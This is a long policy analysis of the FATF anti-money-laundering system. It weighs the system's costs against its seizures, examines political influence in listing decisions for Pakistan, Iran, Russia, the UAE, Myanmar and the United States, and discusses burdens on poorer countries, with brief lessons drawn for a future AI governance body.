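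The cost is just as uncertain. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering: what is success?* (2025) gives an estimate of $206 billion for financial institutions in 2023. The figure comes from a Forrester Consulting survey for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells screening tools to banks and benefits if compliance looks like a huge problem. It also covers other financial-crime compliance, such as checking customers against sanctions lists. An older estimate from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that wants lighter rules, put the cost of the US regime at only $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year. The United States has about a quarter of the world's economy, so even the higher figure would imply only about $32 billion worldwide.

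The table repeats Pol's calculation with numbers more favorable to the system. It uses the low end of Pietschmann and Walker's range for criminal proceeds, the $206 billion cost estimate, and a hypothetical seizure figure five times Pol's.

| | Pol's figures | Kinder figures |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal proceeds | $3,000 billion | $1,400 billion |
| Seized | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| **Share seized** | **0.1%** | **1.1%** |
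| Compliance costs | $300 billion | $206 billion |
| **Cost per dollar seized** | **$100** | **$14** |

Correcting Pol's data cuts the cost per dollar seized by a factor of seven, so his claim that the rules cost a hundred times what they recover is not very reliable. But criminals still keep almost 99% of their money, and that part of his argument holds under any plausible correction.

Recent figures from individual countries do little to change this assessment. Australian police have restrained more than A$1.2 billion in criminal assets since 2020, and the head of AUSTRAC, the country's anti-money-laundering regulator, told Public Accountant in 2025 that this showed the authorities' impact. The total averages less than A$300 million a year, and restraining assets only stops the owners from selling or moving them for now. The total is also hard to interpret because he did not say what share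 of Australian criminal income it represented.

### What seizures leave out

Pol's comparison has a bigger problem than its data, which is that seizing money is only one of the rules' purposes. Comparing a police force's budget with the value of the stolen goods it recovered would make almost any force look like a waste of money, because the calculation would leave out the burglaries that police prevented.

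Seizure statistics don't show whether the regime deters crime or makes laundering harder. A minister may turn down a bribe because he has no safe place to put it. A drug dealer may have to give a professional launderer a larger cut, or keep his cash in a lock-up where rivals can steal it. A high seizure rate would not prove that deterrence was working. The police seize a large share of the world's cocaine, yet traffickers still sell about $85 billion of it a year.

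Reuter and Edwin Truman, in a 2004 book that Public Accountant quotes, calculated that a successful policy might have only a small visible effect. High-level dealers, the only ones who need a launderer, receive at most 25% of the retail price of cocaine or heroin. Suppose a buyer pays $100 and these dealers receive $25. Laundering that $25 costs $1.25 if launderers charge 5%, and $2.50 if tougher rules double the fee to 10%, which Reuter and Truman call "a massive achievement". The dealers might then pass the extra $1.25 on to the buyer, raising the price by 1.25%, which statisticians would struggle to detect in an illegal market.

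This calculation explains why a real effect on laundering could go unseen, but it also implies that even a very successful policy would do little to reduce drug use. The system's defenders would have to look for larger benefits elsewhere, perhaps in cases of corruption or large-scale fraud, where the criminal has to hide most of the proceeds himself.

They can also argue that financial intelligence helps solve other crimes. Pietschmann and Walker regard this as the main reason to have the rules, because investigators can follow the money to the leaders of a criminal group, who rarely handle the drugs themselves. Suppose the police arrest a courier and ask his bank for his records. The law requires the bank to identify him and keep a history of his payments, which may lead the police to his employer. If the employer is convicted, the conviction will count as a drug case, and the statistics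 won't show that the bank's records helped.

Judging by the available numbers, this benefit seems smaller than one would expect from the volume of reporting. American financial institutions filed more than 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2022, and only a fraction led to investigations or convictions. In Singapore, financial intelligence prompted very few laundering investigations, although the police may have used it in many of the others once they were under way. Charles Brown of Blackdot Solutions, a company that wants to sell software to financial intelligence units, wrote in 2026 that the units generally hear nothing back after they pass on a report. If he is right, most units could not tell an assessor how useful their work is.

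### Whether anyone could tell

There is no fair test of whether the FATF's rules reduce laundering, because nobody can observe how much there would be without them. Nearly every country has adopted the standards, leaving hardly any for comparison, and nobody had a reliable measure of laundering before 1990. Even if laundering has grown since then, it may still be far below what it would have been without the rules.

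The number of suspicious-transaction reports from banks does not show whether the regime reduces money laundering. Ferwerda (2018) points out that a rise could mean that criminals are laundering more, that better detection is driving them away, or that banks have become better at spotting the same amount.

Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, conclude that there are no credible estimates, for any country or worldwide, of the total amount that criminals launder or of most of the serious harms the rules are meant to prevent. They credit the system with bringing countries' laws and institutions into line with one another, but find that governments have made hardly any effort to learn how well any part of it achieves its goals. Governments have kept extending the rules anyway. In 2024 Australia's Attorney-General's Department assessed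 how new duties for accountants and other professionals would affect crime, and said that a lack of evidence limited its conclusions.

Other researchers go further. In *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?*, a cost-benefit analysis that he calls tentative, Sproat (2023) finds that the British rules cost billions of pounds and have had no significant impact on drug trafficking or organised criminals' revenue. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, published by RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, cites a recent paper in which Mirko Nazzari and Reuter conclude that the worldwide system has failed to reduce either laundering or the crimes that produce the money.

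That verdict is hard to reconcile with the 2018 article, which Reuter also co-wrote. If there are no credible estimates of how much criminals launder, nobody can show whether the amount has fallen. The evidence shows only that, after more than 30 years and a great deal of spending, the system's supporters cannot point to a reduction. A very large reduction would probably have had visible effects, such as launderers charging much higher fees or investigators finding that major criminals could no longer use the financial system. Kathryn Westmore, a financial-crime researcher at RUSI, told Public Accountant that laundering does not appear to have become substantially harder since the rules came in. A modest effect on laundering, or a larger one on a few kinds of crime, is still quite possible.

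Researchers can measure what firms do much more easily than what criminals do. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) drew on a second round of the shell-company experiment, from 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000 requests. They compared the results with a database of how countries' rules on secrecy and customer checks had changed since 1990. Repeating a test lets researchers check whether firms' behaviour changed after the law did, which no mutual evaluation does. The FATF could have had a baseline from before its rules existed if anyone had run such a test in 1989. Governments that want similar rules for AI developers could still collect a baseline, for example by recording how often developers now skip a safety test or fail to report an incident.

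## Politics in listing decisions

The threat of listing works best if governments believe that the FATF would list any country with the same failings, but many don't. Pakistani officials have accused the FATF of doing India's bidding, and Ukraine has repeatedly and unsuccessfully asked it to blacklist Russia. The United States is on neither the grey list nor the blacklist, although it has dropped most of a rule on company ownership that it adopted partly to meet the FATF's standards.

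Published ratings allow a partial check on these complaints. If the FATF follows its criteria, the countries it lists should have ratings poor enough to qualify, and the countries it releases should have finished their action plans. Favouritism would show up as different treatment of countries with similar records. Favouritism is hard to observe directly because the plenary meets in private and does not publish who objected to what.

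### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

In January 2018 the United States suspended most of its security aid to Pakistan, which it accused of sheltering militants. The following month it asked the FATF to grey-list the country, with support from Britain, France and Germany. China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected, and Pakistan's foreign minister announced a three-month reprieve. According to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections within days. Turkey could not block the proposal alone, and the FATF listed Pakistan in June.

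The stated grounds for listing Pakistan concerned terrorist financing. Pakistan agreed to a 27-item plan that included stopping cash couriers and illegal money-transfer businesses, prosecuting people who raised money for militant groups, and seizing the assets of groups under UN sanctions. One of those groups was Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. A Pakistani court convicted its founder, Hafiz Saeed, of terrorist financing in February 2020, a few days before an FATF plenary.

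American foreign policy probably determined when Pakistan's case came up, but Pakistan's failings were real. In October 2019 the Asia/Pacific Group published an evaluation that rated the country "low" on 10 of the 11 Immediate Outcomes and "partially compliant" or "non-compliant" on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Those ratings would have qualified any country for review without a nomination.

The end of the process caused more resentment than the beginning. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items, all except prosecuting senior leaders of the UN-sanctioned groups. The FATF kept Pakistan on the list and added a second plan of seven items on money laundering, based on the 2019 evaluation. Shah Mahmood Qureshi, the foreign minister, asked whether the FATF was a technical body or a political one. A month later his Indian counterpart, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that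 Pakistan was on the grey list because of India, and Pakistan's foreign ministry took the remark as a confession.

Jaishankar was speaking to supporters and had reason to exaggerate. India had some influence, since one of its officials co-chaired the joint group that monitored Pakistan, but it couldn't keep Pakistan on the list indefinitely. In June 2022 the FATF found that Pakistan had substantially completed both action plans. It then sent a team to check, and removed Pakistan from the list on 21 October.

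After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April 2025, Indian officials called for Pakistan's return to the grey list. The FATF condemned the attack that June and said that it could not have happened without money, but did not name Pakistan. Pakistan was still on neither the grey list nor the black list after the October 2026 plenary. In June 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury, members approved the nomination of an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as the next FATF vice-president, so Pakistan's suspicions are likely to continue.

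### Iran's two conventions

The FATF first called for countermeasures against Iran in 2009. It suspended them in June 2016, five months after Iran's nuclear deal with the major powers took effect, because the Iranian government had committed to an action plan. Iran stayed on the black list during the suspension. Among other things, the plan required Iran to join two UN treaties, the Palermo Convention against organised crime and a convention against terrorist financing.

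Iran's parliament passed the necessary bills, but conservatives in the bodies that review legislation delayed them. They feared the treaties would expose Iran's support for Hezbollah and its methods of evading American sanctions. The deadlines in the plan expired in January 2018. The FATF extended the suspension several times, began to restore the measures in June 2019, and restored them in full on 21 February 2020.

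The timing of the FATF's countermeasures against Iran doesn't fit very well with the view of critics there that the FATF is a tool of American policy. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and Marshall Billingslea, a US Treasury official, became the FATF's president two months later. Yet the FATF didn't restore all the countermeasures until 21 months after the US withdrawal. European governments were trying to save the deal and had good reason to delay, so politics may well have given Iran more time.

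In 2025 Iran ratified the Palermo Convention and approved joining the Terrorist Financing Convention. It attached reservations to both, accepting them only where they were consistent with its constitution and domestic law. Reservations that broad could let it refuse almost any duty by citing its own laws. In October 2025 the FATF found the reservations to the Palermo Convention too broad and Iran's measures to implement it inadequate.

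The FATF was particularly concerned that Iran exempts groups it regards as fighting foreign occupation, colonialism or racism from its rules on terrorist financing. The 2016 plan had told Iran to remove this exemption. Iran calls Hezbollah and Hamas resistance movements, while the United States considers both terrorist organisations. The European Union lists Hamas but only the military wing of Hezbollah, and neither group is on the UN's sanctions lists. The FATF avoids ruling on each group by asking for a law with no exemption for any cause.

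Iran can reasonably point out that Egypt and Jordan, both partners of the United States, attached statements about armed struggle against occupation to the same terrorist-financing convention. Neither is on an FATF list today, though Jordan spent two years on the grey list before leaving it in 2023. The cases are too different to prove bias, because Iran's shortcomings go well beyond the wording of a treaty. In October 2026 the FATF was still asking Iran to criminalize terrorist financing to the required standard and set up a working system for freezing terrorists' assets, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

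### Russia's suspension

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had never suspended a member before. The FATF said that Russia's actions ran counter to the organisation's core principles, which include the security and integrity of the financial system. The decision was not based on Russia's ratings, which included no "low" grade on any outcome in its last full evaluation, in 2019.

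Russia lost its seat in the plenary, but it must still implement the Recommendations and pay its contribution. It also remains an active member of the Eurasian Group, the regional body for much of the former Soviet Union. The suspension included no request that banks treat Russian payments differently.

Ukraine has asked the FATF at one plenary after another to take that last step and blacklist Russia. It argues that Russia buys weapons from Iran and North Korea, which are both on the black list, and helps them evade sanctions. Press reports have named China, India and South Africa among the members that resisted. In 2023 some also reported that Russia had warned India that a listing could endanger their energy and arms deals. These accounts rely on unnamed officials and leaked documents, but China and India had clear reasons to resist. Both buy large amounts of Russian oil, and a blacklisting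 would have required extra checks on the payments, whereas suspending Russia had almost no effect on either country.

The refusal to blacklist Russia is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because Russia's grades would not have qualified it for a review. Ukraine was asking for an exception like the one the United States had obtained for Pakistan. The grades predate the war, however, so they are a poor guide to what Russian banks do now. Support from friendly governments also fairly clearly mattered in both cases. China stopped defending Pakistan after a few days, while Russia's partners have opposed blacklisting it for more than three years.

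### The United Arab Emirates' quick exit

The United Arab Emirates went on the grey list in March 2022 after a weak evaluation and left in February 2024. The FATF said the country had completed its action plan and passed an on-site visit. Anti-corruption groups doubted that much had changed in Dubai, where wealthy Russians had moved a lot of money since the invasion of Ukraine. In April 2024 the European Parliament refused to take the country off the EU's separate high-risk list. The European Commission got it removed the following year, shortly after opening trade talks with the Emirates.

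If powerful allies had sped up the United Arab Emirates' removal from the grey list, the country should have left sooner than comparable countries. The table covers all 14 jurisdictions that the FATF added to the list between June 2021 and February 2023.

| Jurisdiction | Months on the grey list |
|---|---|
| Malta | 12 |
| Gibraltar | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 |
| Jordan | 24 |
| Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania, Turkey | 32 |
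| Mozambique | 36 |
| Mali, Philippines | 44 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 48 |
| Haiti, South Sudan | Still listed after more than 60 |

The Emirates' stay on the grey list was short but not exceptional. The three jurisdictions that left first are the three richest. They have well-staffed regulators and influential allies, since Malta belongs to the EU and Gibraltar is a British territory. The table does not show how much each advantage helped. But diplomatic influence alone does not seem to have helped much, because South Africa and Turkey, both in the G20, took exactly as long to leave as Tanzania.

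Fourteen cases are too few for a proper test, and research on the FATF has mostly measured how listing affects a country rather than how the FATF chooses which countries to list. A good study of bias would compare countries with similar ratings but different political ties, measured for example by how often they vote with the United States at the UN. Even that could miss some of the bias, because the ratings themselves may be political. Some assessors have complained that plenaries changed their findings for political reasons, and any allies that got better ratings this way would appear to have avoided listing on merit.

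### Japan and Myanmar

Myanmar missed a deadline for reforms and went on the black list in October 2022, a year and a half after a military coup. On the last day of the October 2026 plenary, bdnews24's *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026) reported that Japan was trying to get the country removed. The report cited a senior Japanese official and a second person, who said that at least one other major Asian country was also pushing for this. The Japanese official gave economic reasons, saying that many Japanese companies had stayed in Myanmar after the coup and that removal would make it easier to do business there.

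Neither source claimed that Myanmar had finished its reforms. In June the FATF was still urging the country to investigate and prosecute money laundering. Myanmar also has large scam compounds, some run by militias allied to the military, where gangs force captive workers to defraud people online.

Japan's finance ministry denied the report the following week, saying that the government was not seeking Myanmar's removal and wanted the country to improve its controls, according to *日本财政部否认推动将缅甸移出反洗钱黑名单* in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. One of the two original sources stood by his account. A spokesman for Myanmar's government said that the United States, China, Japan, India, South Korea and Indonesia had recognised its efforts, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. An Iranian deputy finance minister made a similar claim in December 2024, saying that Japan had promised to be Iran's voice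 in the G7, according to Tehran Times' *Japan to help Iran resolve differences with FATF*.

Myanmar stayed on the list, whatever Japan did. The FATF strengthened its statement, urging the country to deal with the scams and warning of tougher action. Iran has also stayed on the list. The consensus rule helps explain both results, and why Russia avoided being listed. A few determined members can block either a listing or a removal, so lobbying is more likely to succeed when it aims to keep a country's status unchanged.

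### The defence from published criteria

The FATF responds to accusations of bias mainly by saying that it bases its decisions on published criteria. Anyone can look up a country's grades and compare them with the thresholds for a review. The FATF's statements also list the tasks that each grey-listed country still has to complete. When the FATF removed four countries from the grey list in October 2026, its president, Giles Thomson, named a specific improvement for each. Monaco, for example, had seized more property suspected of coming from crime, The Tribune reported.

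This is a substantial defence, because a government that wants to protect an ally has to explain away a public report, and one that wants to punish a rival needs some evidence of failings. The first blacklist, which used separate criteria that applied only to non-members, gave its targets much less protection.

But the criteria leave several decisions to the plenary's judgment. Members can nominate a country regardless of its grades, and they decide how long to wait after a deadline passes and when to move from a warning to countermeasures. Outsiders cannot check how they use this discretion. When reporters asked about Myanmar during the October meeting, a secretariat spokesperson said the discussions were confidential.

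The criteria can also favour some countries even when applied correctly, because members chose the thresholds. The latest evaluation of the United States is the clearest example.

### The United States and its company register

The 2016 evaluation of the United States found that investigators often could not find out in time who owned an American company. Congress responded in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Reporting began on 1 January 2024. In March 2024, the FATF raised the country's grade on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The Act was one of its reasons, according to JD Supra.

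A year later, under a new administration, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. It also told the foreign companies that still had to report to leave out any American owners. These exemptions covered more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026), an article on a study by Congress's audit office. The auditors recommended that the Treasury find ways to deal with the resulting risks, but the Treasury disagreed.

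In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemptions permanent and announced that it would delete the information it held on Americans (Mondaq, *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed*, 2026). The agency had received about 15 million reports from American companies before the change. It cited privacy and data security as its reasons for the deletion, which many people who commented on the rule had requested.

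The FATF's assessors visited in March 2026, between the interim rule and the final one. The plenary adopted their report in October, and the FATF published it on 1 December. The assessors rated the United States "high" or "substantial" on nine of the 11 outcomes, and "compliant" or "largely compliant" on 30 of the 40 Recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). US authorities had convicted 6,441 people of money laundering between 2021 and 2025 and recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets. They had also made TD Bank pay about $3.1 billion in penalties after the bank processed more than $400 million for a laundering network and failed to report it promptly.

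The other two outcomes were rated "low". *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece by a writer on offshore finance, quotes the report at length. Company and trust ownership received the same grade as in 2016. The assessors estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would now have to report, compared with the 32 million the original rule was meant to cover. The US authorities had not shown them that such a narrow rule matched the risks. Supervision of non-financial businesses was rated "low" because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents still have no comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering. The grade on Recommendation 24 fell back to "partially compliant".

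So the FATF did not excuse its most powerful member, the United States. *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the OECD had reached a similar verdict in June, when it found the country only partially compliant with its obligations on ownership information. But on 6 November, before outsiders could read the FATF's evaluation, the Treasury announced that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system, which was true of most of the grades.

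The plenary put the United States in enhanced follow-up, which is not the grey list. The table compares US grades with three of the four thresholds for a review that could lead to listing. It omits the threshold based on the six core Recommendations, which don't include company ownership. Canada's grades come from Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026).

| | Threshold for review | United States, 2026 | Canada, 2026 | Pakistan, 2019 |
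|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated "partially compliant" or "non-compliant" | 15 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Outcomes rated "low" | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Outcomes rated "low" or "moderate", if at least two are "low" | 9 | 2 | Does not apply | 11 |

The United States is far from any of these limits, so it didn't need special favour from the FATF to stay off the grey list. It did benefit when some members earlier refused to let a single "low" trigger a review. Kuwait, by contrast, has to make its ownership register accurate before it can leave the grey list. Kuwait had worse grades overall, but a hidden owner in Delaware can probably do more harm than one in Kuwait City because the American financial system is much larger.

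The United States has three years to carry out a roadmap that calls for restoring reporting on American owners and ensuring that federal agencies can quickly find out who owns domestic companies. Restoring that reporting would mean reversing the rule that FinCEN has just made permanent. Before the results came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the country would ever be grey-listed. A few allies would be enough to block such a decision.

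Market pressure is also unlikely to force the United States to reform if the plenary won't. In Julia Morse's account of how listing works, banks demand reform because foreign banks threaten to drop them. American banks have complained about the exemptions, saying that they cannot identify risky companies' owners alone. But no foreign bank can threaten to cut them off from dollars, so their government can ignore the complaint with little consequence. The best chance of reform may be a change of administration, since a new president takes office in January 2029 and the three years run until late that year.

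## Who makes the rules and what they cost poorer countries

The United States now fails the FATF's standard on company ownership, but it helped to write that standard. Most of the roughly 200 jurisdictions that the FATF's standards cover had no vote on them. No low-income country is among the FATF's 40 members, and South Africa is the only member from Africa.

Critics object that the FATF can seriously harm a country for breaking rules that its government never voted on, no parliament ratified and no court can review. Defenders answer that governments agreed to the rules, that regional bodies represent those governments, that the FATF is accountable to elected ministers, and that the rules work. These are separate claims about consent, representation, accountability and results, and a body could fail on the first three and still do some good.

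### Consent under threat

Formally, almost every government outside the FATF has agreed to the standards, because its regional body endorsed them and its parliament passed the laws to implement them.

However, a government that would rather stay out has little choice. U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a review of the debate, notes that the FATF can send a country to the review group just for not joining a regional body. A country can also be reviewed for delaying the publication of an evaluation. A country that refuses the standards can therefore end up on the same list as one that accepts them but fails to meet them.

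Consent given under pressure still has some force. Governments that accept IMF loans because the alternatives are worse still have to keep to the terms. But according to a UN office for Africa cited by U4, some countries rushed laws through under threat of sanctions and then failed to apply them because they lacked money, expertise or political will.

A country that endorsed the Recommendations in 2000 also has to meet everything the FATF has added since, whereas a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. The FATF can update its standards quickly because it doesn't wait for non-members to agree. An AI body that gained speed the same way would also hold countries to rules they hadn't agreed to.

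### A voice without a veto

Low- and middle-income countries take part mainly through their regional bodies (FSRBs), whose delegates attend meetings, see confidential papers and comment on draft standards. The FATF's principles for dealing with these bodies state that it "depends on input from the FSRBs as much as from its own members".

A regional body cannot block a Task Force decision. The consensus rule gives Iceland, with about 400,000 people, an effective veto, while the Eastern and Southern Africa group, which covers some 20 countries, has none. The group's delegates also have to speak for countries that may want quite different rules, such as Mauritius, an offshore financial centre, and Malawi, where most people deal in cash.

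Outsiders cannot tell how often a regional body's comments change a standard, because the FATF doesn't publish detailed records of its meetings. Moraes, cited by U4, concluded in 2022 that the regional bodies devote a disproportionate share of their work to monitoring compliance rather than influencing the standards. Some FATF members share this complaint, and Mexico was already pushing for the regional bodies to have a larger role when it held the presidency in 2010 and 2011.

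The FATF's members include China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, and together the member countries have about 60% of the world's people, so it is a little unfair to call the FATF a club of rich countries. It is much more representative by population than by number of countries. But the Indian government, for example, has no duty to consider what a new rule would cost Malawi, which is not a member.

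In 2021 a UN panel on financial integrity recommended that groups of countries share seats, as they do on the IMF's executive board. Critics of such ideas often object that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote would weaken the standards. It could well do so, because some of the new voters would profit from secrecy. But existing members also weaken the system, as a few did when they blocked the single-"low" rule.

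Adding seats is also difficult in practice because the FATF decides by consensus, which gives each new member a veto. It could probably admit many more countries only if it settled some questions by majority vote, and its most powerful members would then lose their vetoes on those questions.

### Nowhere to appeal

A country can dispute its grades with the assessors and then before the plenary, but it has no further appeal. The plenary writes the standards, approves the grades and decides on listing. Van Duyne and colleagues, whom U4 cites, call this a serious lack of separation of powers. The plenary can overrule the assessors only by consensus among members other than the country under review, so any one of those members can block a correction.

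People on the UN's al-Qaida sanctions list have more protection than countries listed by the FATF. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review their requests for removal. In 2021 three researchers at RUSI proposed a similar office to investigate grievances about the FATF's decisions. The FATF has not created one, although a listing can affect everyone in a country.

The FATF depends on banks' reactions to its grey list to make governments comply. This makes it less convincing to argue, as defenders could, that the FATF imposes no penalty and, like a credit-rating agency, only publishes an opinion that banks decide how to use.

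A listed country has no right of appeal against banks' decisions. The FATF put Vanuatu on its grey list after a poor evaluation in 2015, and Australian and American banks closed their accounts there. Vanuatu's parliament quickly amended the law and the FATF took the country off the list, but the European Union kept it on its own high-risk list. The government still had to persuade the EU and each bank separately.

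The FATF answers to its member governments, whose ministers approve its mandate, but their influence over its staffing may be too strong. David Lewis, who ran the secretariat, said after he left that he had been under constant pressure to fill posts with members' own staff instead of choosing the best candidates in open competition. He also criticised how informally members choose the president. A poorer country with a grievance has reason to doubt that the secretariat is independent.

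### What compliance cost three small states

Jason Sharman, who later ran the shell-company experiments, and the development economist Percy Mistry studied the costs of the new rules in three small offshore centres, Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu. Their 2008 book for the Commonwealth, *Considering the Consequences*, found that the costs exceeded any benefits they could identify. All three countries had adopted the rules mainly because they feared being blacklisted.

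The table draws on the book's last chapter, the Commonwealth's *Case Study Synthesis, Conclusions and Future Directions*. The figures are mostly for 2000 to 2006.

| | Barbados | Mauritius | Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore finance as a share of government revenue | More than 10% | About 5% | 5.5% |
| Staff of the financial intelligence unit | Too few for its duties | 27 | 1 |
| Private firms that needed substantially more compliance staff | 44% | 75% of management companies, 47% of banks | 17% |
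| Government revenue from offshore finance after 2000 | Grew more slowly | Grew more slowly | Fee revenue halved by 2005 |

The 27 staff of Mauritius's financial intelligence unit received about 70 suspicious-transaction reports a year, fewer than three each. Vanuatu's unit had a single officer, and reviewers said it needed at least two more people. Neither country seems to have matched its spending to its risks.

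Some agencies moved staff from checking that banks had enough capital to checking that they followed the new anti-money-laundering rules. A bank failure would probably hurt a small island more than a foreigner's hidden account would. This reduction in capital checks is the easiest burden to overlook, and the regulators did not try to estimate it when the researchers surveyed them.

Foreign donors mostly helped draft laws and train officials. They rarely paid recurring expenses like salaries or rent. This kind of aid can improve a country's technical grades but still leave it without the investigators it needs to enforce the laws.

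Vanuatu also lost income. It had 35 to 40 offshore banks before it changed its law in 2002, and only seven in 2003. Each bank paid the government about $8,750 a year, so losing about 30 of them cost the government roughly $260,000 a year, or about $1 million from 2003 to 2006. Firms that managed the banks may have lost another $3 million to $4 million.

Some of the banks may have been in Vanuatu because it asked few questions, and other countries would have borne the resulting harm, so not all of the lost fees should count against the FATF. Vanuatu still lost that income, and nobody compensated it.

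Regulators in all three countries said the reforms had improved their reputation with investors, but they could not point to any extra business when the researchers asked for evidence. During a workshop in Vanuatu, most people who had claimed a better reputation changed their answer and said the country had only avoided the damage of being blacklisted. The regulators rarely if ever mentioned a benefit at home, such as less corruption or local money laundering.

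The study is limited because offshore centres have more business to lose than most poor countries, and the survey respondents had an interest in the outcome. The three countries were also under pressure from the OECD and the Financial Stability Forum, a group of financial authorities, so the FATF's rules did not cause all of the costs. But the officials' failure to name a local benefit is still significant, because many of them supported the reforms.

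*A difficult balancing act* (2021) describes similar choices in Samoa, which has to meet complex global rules with few regulators and other urgent uses for its money. An AI body could spare such countries much of this cost by asking for inspectors only where there are advanced AI systems to inspect.

### What poorer countries get in return

Poorer countries could gain a lot from anti-money-laundering rules. If a minister on a modest salary buys three apartment blocks, an investigator can find out where the money came from, provided the banks keep proper records and report suspicious payments. Sharman and Chaikin (2009), in *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems*, describe the rules as powerful tools against corruption, but find that developing countries rarely get this benefit despite paying a lot for their systems. One likely obstacle is that the officials who would open such a case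 often answer to the people it would expose.

Poorer countries may gain more from other countries applying the rules well than from applying them themselves. Corrupt leaders tend to hide stolen money in foreign financial centres, so a Swiss bank's checks can matter more to Nigeria than a Nigerian bank's. Switzerland has returned to Nigeria more than $1 billion stolen by the dictator Sani Abacha and his circle. The FATF was far from the only reason, but this is the best argument that poorer countries benefit. It supports strict rules in rich countries, though, rather than costly ones in poor countries.

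The FATF's own grades suggest that the system achieves little in the least developed countries. The Tribune reported that assessors have rated 84% of outcomes there "low". Critics can take this as evidence that the rules don't suit those countries, and defenders as evidence that those countries need the rules because their controls are weak. The grades are consistent with both views, since either a bad rule or the lack of a police force can lead to a "low" grade.

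It does show that the grading is not much use to these governments, because when about five in six grades are the lowest available, they cannot help a finance minister decide what to fix first. Staff shortages are not unique to poor countries. After its October 2026 summit, the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, a group of officials, banks and researchers, concluded in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) that resources are stretched even in wealthy economies.

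### Remittances

Some costs fall on people who have never heard of the FATF. Many families in Somalia depend on remittances from relatives abroad. Somalia had almost no working banks after the state collapsed, so the money went through small transfer companies that needed accounts at Western banks.

In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money transfer company, that it would close its account, citing the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing. Dahabshiil went to court and won a delay. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled a large share of transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed its accounts for money transfer companies after American regulators had ordered it to improve its controls.

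National regulators and the threat of large fines influenced these decisions more than any FATF list did. But the FATF was partly responsible, because the laws the banks feared breaking implemented its standards. The closures may also have undermined the aim of those laws, since a migrant who can't use a licensed company may give cash to a courier instead.

The FATF asks banks to keep remittances flowing, and repeated the request in its October 2026 statement on Myanmar, according to The National Law Review. But a bank faces no FATF penalty for closing a transfer company's account, and can be fined for keeping the account open if it is misused.

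### Recommendation 8 and charities

Under Recommendation 8, countries should protect non-profit organisations from misuse by terrorists. It began as one of the special recommendations of October 2001, when governments feared that al-Qaida was raising money through charities. The early guidance called non-profits "particularly vulnerable", which suggested that governments should monitor all of them. The FATF dropped that phrase in 2016.

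A government that wants to control its critics can use a rule like this to present a restrictive law as an international obligation, and few members of parliament will know what the FATF really asked for. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that it described as a response to its FATF evaluation. The law increased inspections of associations and let the interior minister suspend any of their officials charged with terrorist financing. Turkish prosecutors had often brought terrorism charges against journalists and activists, so human-rights groups expected the government to use the new power against them too.

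The FATF didn't endorse that approach. When it grey-listed Turkey in October 2021, it urged the country to supervise non-profits according to risk. In November 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 again to make clear that measures should be focused, proportionate and limited to the organisations that a country has found to be at risk.

These substantial corrections make it harder for a government to claim that the FATF requires a crackdown. But they came more than a decade after the original rule, and a charity that has lost its bank account or its directors cannot complain to the FATF. The FATF usually learns of a bad law when assessors visit, which may be years later.

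### The FATF's reforms

In 2021 the FATF began a study of the unintended consequences of its standards. *Why FATF's Workstream on Unintended Consequences Matters to IFCs*, an article in the offshore trade magazine IFC Review, lists the study's four subjects: de-risking, financial exclusion, the suppression of non-profits and threats to human rights. The FATF had accepted that its critics were describing real problems, but said the study was not an investigation, so nobody had to establish who had closed which accounts or whether a particular government had abused Recommendation 8.

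The most concrete change came in February 2025. The FATF replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the Recommendations, and defined a proportionate measure as one that matches the level of risk and effectively reduces it. The new word would mean little by itself, but three other changes gave it more force:

- Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower.
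- Supervisors must take account of how firms manage their risks, so that firms do not apply excessive checks because they only partly understand them.
- Opening an account remotely counts as a possible sign of higher risk only if the bank has not taken steps to reduce that risk.

About 1.4 billion people have no bank account, and many of them lack the documents that banks ask for. Suppose a market trader in Malawi has a voter card but no proof of address. A bank could give her an account with a low limit on balances and transfers, and ask for more documents only if she wanted to exceed it. She could then save and receive money, but the account would be too small to be useful to a launderer.

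The change for supervisors may matter most, because banks ask for too much paperwork largely out of fear of their supervisors. But it can't fully protect the trader's bank from its New York correspondent. The FATF still requires extra checks on foreign correspondent accounts, and the New York bank may see a bank with thousands of lightly checked customers as a bigger risk.

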